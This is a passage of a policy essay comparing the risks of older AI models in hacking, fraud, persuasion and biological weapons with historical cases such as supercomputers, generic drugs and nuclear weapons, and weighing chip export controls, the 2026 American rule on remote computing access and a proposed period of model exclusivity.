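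Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, seven months after Glasswing began. If Claude Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the earlier Mythos Preview, the buffer that began in April had probably ended by then, with only about an eighth of the reported open-source flaws patched. This is only a rough test of Toner's proposal, because a model that succeeds on a simulated network may not succeed on well-defended real ones. Still, the buffer gave companies with their own security staff time to do a great deal, though it was too short for many volunteers.

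Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in, for far less than it cost to build the model. Removing the skill also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to find flaws in their own software. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention.

### Fraud and persuasion

Criminals can use AI to write convincing messages and imitate voices. People do not get better at spotting fakes each time a new model is released, so advances in AI do not automatically protect them. Imitation also has a ceiling, so a model that can copy a voice well enough to fool the speaker's family will still be able to do so when much better models exist.

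However, a thief also has to get the money out, and a bank can examine the payment instead of the voice. Anthropic says its model Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is a single success, and Anthropic chose to report it. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes the general method, in which a defensive model learns what normal activity looks like, along with known patterns of phishing and card fraud, and flags anything unusual.

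False alarms limit how strict such a system can be. If one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent and the system wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it will stop about 100 honest customers for every fraud it catches. A better model can reduce that number. Banks can also use simple checks that do not depend on recognising a fake voice, such as calling the customer back on a known number or delaying the first payment to a new account.

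Fraudsters need contact details for their victims and accounts to receive the money, but both are far less scarce than fissile material. Many people can attempt fraud, and each attempt usually does limited damage. Old models will therefore probably remain a nuisance, with the greatest harm to people whose banks have weak checks or who make payments that can't be reversed.

The success of mass persuasion depends more on competing messages. Pilz and colleagues describe competition for an audience's attention as zero-sum, so propaganda from an old model has to compete with everything else people see, including messages written with newer models. An old model that is good at manipulation could remain effective in a long private conversation with an isolated person, where it has less competition. Detection alone is also a weak defence against persuasion, because a misleading message can look just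 like an honest one. There is no public tally of attacks and defences for persuasion, as there is for software flaws, so this judgement rests mainly on reasoning.

### Help with biological weapons

A pathogen can infect people no matter how advanced their country's AI is. Better AI may help scientists design a treatment, but testing it, manufacturing it and getting it to patients can still take months, whereas a software patch can reach millions of computers in a day.

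Preparation can make up for some of this difference. Toner's suggestions include vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, better disease monitoring, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences would help even if nobody knew which pathogen an attacker would choose. But someone has to pay for them and build them in advance, and few would get much cheaper just because AI improved.

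The time to prepare may also be short. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices create known pathogens. Open-weight models have since caught up with the leading models of early 2025 on general tests. If those tests are a fair guide to how much a model can help in biology, that buffer has ended. For some specialised models, there may be hardly any buffer. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein program AlphaFold took about a thousand times less computation to train than GPT-3, a language model of the same period. Many groups might be able to afford a dangerous model of this kind from the start.

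But advice alone is not enough to make a weapon. Choussat cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that spent millions of dollars trying to produce anthrax and failed because it used a harmless vaccine strain. An expert adviser could have pointed out the mistake, and Choussat concludes that a shortage of expertise has been an important obstacle. But even with the right strain, the sect might have failed for other reasons. An AI model that coaches a beginner in a laboratory also has to convey the kind of tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked.

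Materials are also an obstacle, though a weaker one than in nuclear programmes, because biology has no input that can be restricted quite as effectively as fissile material. Living organisms reproduce, and most laboratory equipment has many legitimate uses.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough, because people can run capable models on their own hardware, where no provider can detect misuse. This is a good argument against relying on supervising models, but a weaker one against screening suppliers, since a person with a private copy of a model still has to get biological materials from somewhere.

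### Which comparison fits each capability

| What an old model can do | Closer comparison | What the comparison depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in well-maintained software | Supercomputer | Owners scan with better models and install fixes quickly |
| Find flaws in neglected software | Bomb, though usually with far less damage | Nobody repairs or disconnects the system |
| Deceive a bank or its customers | In between | The bank checks payments independently |
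| Spread propaganda to a mass audience | Supercomputer | Other messages compete for the same attention |
| Help make a biological weapon | Bomb | Users can obtain materials and master the laboratory work |

The same model can therefore be nearly harmless to one target and dangerous to another. A cloud company may have removed every flaw that a two-year-old model can find, while a hospital still uses a device whose manufacturer closed years ago. The hospital can solve this without better AI, by replacing the device or taking it off the network.

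Biological weapons are the hardest of these cases because they could do enormous damage and defences against them are slow to build. The main protection is that the practical work of making them is difficult. That protection could weaken if AI gets better at guiding people through laboratory work or if automated equipment does more of it. Even a model that had not changed since its release would then become more dangerous.

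## Arguments from the cases about concentration and control of AI

Some AI models may stay dangerous after better ones appear, so governments have a reason to stop those models from spreading. But limiting AI to a few companies and states would give them a great deal of power. Writers on AI policy have used history, mostly the history of nuclear weapons, to argue about both problems.

### Few leaders, but not always the same ones

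The high cost of the leading edge kept the number of leaders small in supercomputing, medicine and nuclear weapons, but the leaders sometimes changed.

Since 2002 the fastest computer on the TOP500 has always been in the United States, Japan or China, and the lead has passed between them nine times. None of them gained much lasting power from holding the lead, because a rival with a few hundred million dollars could usually build a faster machine within a few years.

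Large drug companies keep their position much longer than any one drug does. Generics took most of Lipitor's market almost immediately, but Pfizer still had the money and staff to run large trials. AI looks similar so far. Open-weight models soon match each leading model on most public tests, but very few companies can spend as much on computation as Anthropic does. Which of those few companies leads still changes.

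The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, writes in Asterisk magazine that a 1949 American intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one within months of that report. The monopoly also gave Washington less influence than one might expect, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 without a bomb. The lasting advantage came from having any usable arsenal, because even a small, old-fashioned one makes other states very reluctant to invade.

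Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons did little to restrain the states that already had them. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. Controls on AI could likewise hold back followers while leaving the leaders free to extend their lead.

AI could also differ from all three cases if a lead in AI speeds up further research, because a lead of a few months might then become permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation".

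In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that such a lead would overturn nuclear deterrence. A state could not realistically test a first strike meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and the rival could use decoys or other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic advantage therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would let one great power conquer another. It is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, or for people worried about the power of their own government or of a large company.

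Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that might give one state a monopoly. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

However, nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while this scheme requires a state to attack before its rival succeeds. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants is a closer comparison. It destroyed the plants but left inspectors unable to account for the uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly miss copies of a model stored elsewhere. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. A state could therefore attack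 because it wrongly believes its rival is about to succeed.

### Arguments from nuclear restraint

Robichaud draws a hopeful conclusion from the small number of nuclear-armed states: "The possible is not inevitable." In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so, but most countries that became able to build it later did resist.

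Robichaud thinks people who want to manage AI risks should not despair if the first rules are weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three decades to become a strong system, and India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 served as warnings. He advises regulators to look for choke points, and thinks computation is the most likely one for AI. He also stresses norms, because most leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something their countries should not have.

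The lesson about weak rules is the hardest to apply to AI. Nuclear weapons spread so slowly that governments had decades to correct their mistakes, whereas open-weight models follow the leading models within months. Developers would also be more tempted to break a norm against dangerous AI than most states were to build the bomb. Most states that renounced the bomb gave up little they needed, especially if an ally protected them, but an AI developer that holds back may lose customers to a rival. Robichaud acknowledges that the nuclear taboo followed the suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI has many civilian benefits.

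*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear comparison for three reasons. First, AI has uses in almost every industry, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is a weapon. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, even the oldest type of nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with its performance.

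The last point is true of most military and commercial uses, but it partly supports controls, because if a somewhat better model gives a somewhat greater advantage, delaying a rival even briefly is useful. The point also does not apply to capabilities that stay dangerous after better models appear, such as help with biological weapons.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that bombs and advanced AI models both require physical inputs that few can supply, but they think the differences matter more. A country can run an ordinary nuclear power station without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can check for those two steps. AI has no similar step that separates safe uses from dangerous ones, because the same model could help one person design a medicine and another make a nerve agent. AI models also have different makers from bombs,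 since companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do with AI than try to stop them from having it. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and a Cold War agreement under which American and Soviet ships notified each other of dangerous manoeuvres. States could similarly announce large training runs. Such agreements may restrain governments that care about their reputations or fear retaliation, but they would do little about a criminal group with a downloaded model, the kind of actor Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop.

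### Chips and fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip's buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said they were.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | A fixed amount for each bomb | Tens of thousands for a leading training run, but sometimes one to run a finished model |
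| Ageing | Stays usable for decades | A dollar buys about 49% more performance each year |
| Copying the product | Each new bomb needs more material | A trained model costs almost nothing to copy |
| Other uses | Mainly power stations and research reactors | A very wide range of computing |

For training at the leading edge, chips may be an even better choke point than fissile material is for nuclear weapons. Kemp concluded that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. AI Frontiers predicts that this concentration will be temporary and cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China. But China has not closed the gap yet. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that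 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

The ageing of chips also helps whoever controls their supply. At the recent rate of improvement, a buyer cut off for five years would be using chips that do about a seventh as much per dollar as the newest ones. By contrast, a state that has made enough plutonium for a bomb does not need to keep up with anyone. But better training methods make old chips more useful in absolute terms.

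Chips are a poor choke point once somebody has published a model that runs on a gaming graphics card, because no government could track all such cards. Chip controls can still limit how many copies someone runs. That limit would matter to an army that wanted millions of AI agents working at once, but hardly at all to one person who wanted advice.

Chips do have one advantage over uranium, because their makers can build controls into them. A chip can estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from known points, accurately enough to show which country it is in. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a coded authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these features to be perfect, but think each would make smuggling harder.

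### The American rule on remote use

A company can train a model on chips it does not own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign computing capacity that China used remotely in 2026 at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

That forecast came before an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

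Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre selling "significant" computing capacity to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already sell such capacity have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies.

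"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which avoids a weakness of the old MTOPS limits, which buyers could get around by combining several permitted machines.

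The next table shows how long three known training runs would take on that many chips and at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The times assume that chips average a third of their maximum speed.

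| Model | Operations | 760 H100s | Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 9 months | 2.5 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 8 years | 4 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 63 years | 7 months |

The limit is therefore low enough to prevent an unlicensed leading training run in any one foreign data centre. But China can already repeat many earlier runs on its own chips. These times are optimistic, because Horinger probably has many users and a developer needs far more computation for experiments than for the final run. The gap at the leading edge is large. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. With Epoch AI's larger estimate of 1.5 million H100s for Colossus 2, the share would be about 5%.

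Losing remote access would therefore hurt China, since its computing capacity abroad was about twelve times that of Horinger. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the new rule could delay it until 2027.

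Slower releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company is two months behind on the day of each release and falls further behind until the next one. It is five months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and eight months behind if it releases one every year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

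These are expectations rather than measured effects, since the rule is only weeks old. Chips are also only part of the explanation. The Business Times reports that Z.AI was already late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, and one developer with weak safeguards can be enough to keep it possible.

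The lag formula gives a rough idea of how much more delay is possible. If China had a twenty-fifth of the computing capacity, could copy nothing, and training methods improved 3.5-fold a year, it would be about 2.6 years behind. In practice China has foreign chips and published research, so the real lag should be shorter. Tight controls might extend a delay of months towards two years, but there is little reason to expect them to work for decades, as nuclear controls have.

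American policy has not been consistent either. Before January 2026 the government presumed it would refuse exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, but since then it has reviewed them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The November rule also removed a separate export category for certain AI model weights, which an unenforced rule of January 2025 had created.

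### A fixed period of exclusivity

A fixed period of exclusivity for AI, followed by planned release, would be an option between restricting it indefinitely and letting it spread freely. The idea is an inference from the Hatch-Waxman Act, which gave original drug makers a limited period without competition and then made copying easy. Klyman and Piliero mention pharmaceuticals among the fields that AI policy could learn from, and AI Frontiers names the FDA as a model for setting standards, but neither proposes this scheme.

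A developer might have sole control of a new model for a year. It would sell access, and courts would penalise rivals that distilled the model. Defenders could use the year to repair software and prepare in other ways. The developer would then publish the weights. It would probably lose less than a drug company does when a patent expires, because an AI model loses much of its commercial value within a year anyway.

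The first difficulty is enforcing the exclusivity period. A drug patent stops a rival from selling the same drug even if the rival discovered it independently, but no regulator can enforce such a ban on AI models worldwide. If a foreign company published an equally good model after four months, the remaining eight months would restrain only companies that obeyed the rule.

A more serious objection is that nobody can recall a published model. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Pharmacies could stop selling it and patients stop taking it. If testers found a similar problem in an AI model after release, people who wanted to misuse it would keep their copies. Hendrycks and colleagues call such capabilities "irreversibly proliferated". They want an international ban on publishing any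 model with the skills of an expert virologist.

A safer version would require testing the model at the end of the period instead of guaranteeing its release. Models whose risks fade as defences improve could then become public, while those that could help make biological weapons would stay restricted. But tests can miss dangers, and people may later find ways to make the same model more capable.

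Exclusivity could also end without publication of the model, but the developer would have to let several other companies host it, with the same monitoring and power to refuse requests. As with generic drugs, competition among the hosts might lower the price. Regulators could still order all the hosts to switch off a dangerous model, but each additional host would be another target for thieves.

### What control costs

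A strict system of chip control would give great power to whoever ran it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that chips should need regular authorisation to keep working. The official or company issuing the authorisations could then shut down the computing of a rival, a newspaper or an entire country. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay by someone who advised the US government on chip export controls, warns that political leaders could use such a system to make their power permanent.

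The essay also explains why uranium is a misleading precedent for AI. Governments can monitor nuclear fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity, but AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so closely supervising how people use them would intrude on an enormous range of legitimate work. The writer spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Other researchers may still find one, but governments should not plan on having it.

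International inspection faces a related obstacle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI are so similar that checking an agreement would expose military and economic secrets. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as distinct hardware or watermarks for military ones. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of valuable markets. But the cartel could also use its standards to keep out competitors, which would make concentration worse.

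Restrictions also have economic costs. Researchers and small companies lose tools they could have adapted, defenders lose models they could have run on private data, and suppliers lose customers. The Business Times reports that by late November, data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. The rule may not explain all of that fall.

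*Draconian measures can increase the risk* still accepts some export controls and rules requiring computing companies to know their customers. These are less burdensome when they apply only to very large users. But as Toner pointed out, a given capability gets cheaper over time. If training methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year, a developer could match GPT-5 after five years with about 500 times less computation. Sixty-four H100s, which fit into eight ordinary AI servers, could do the work in about ten weeks. By then, a government would have to supervise thousands of small businesses and university departments to keep that capability out of reach.
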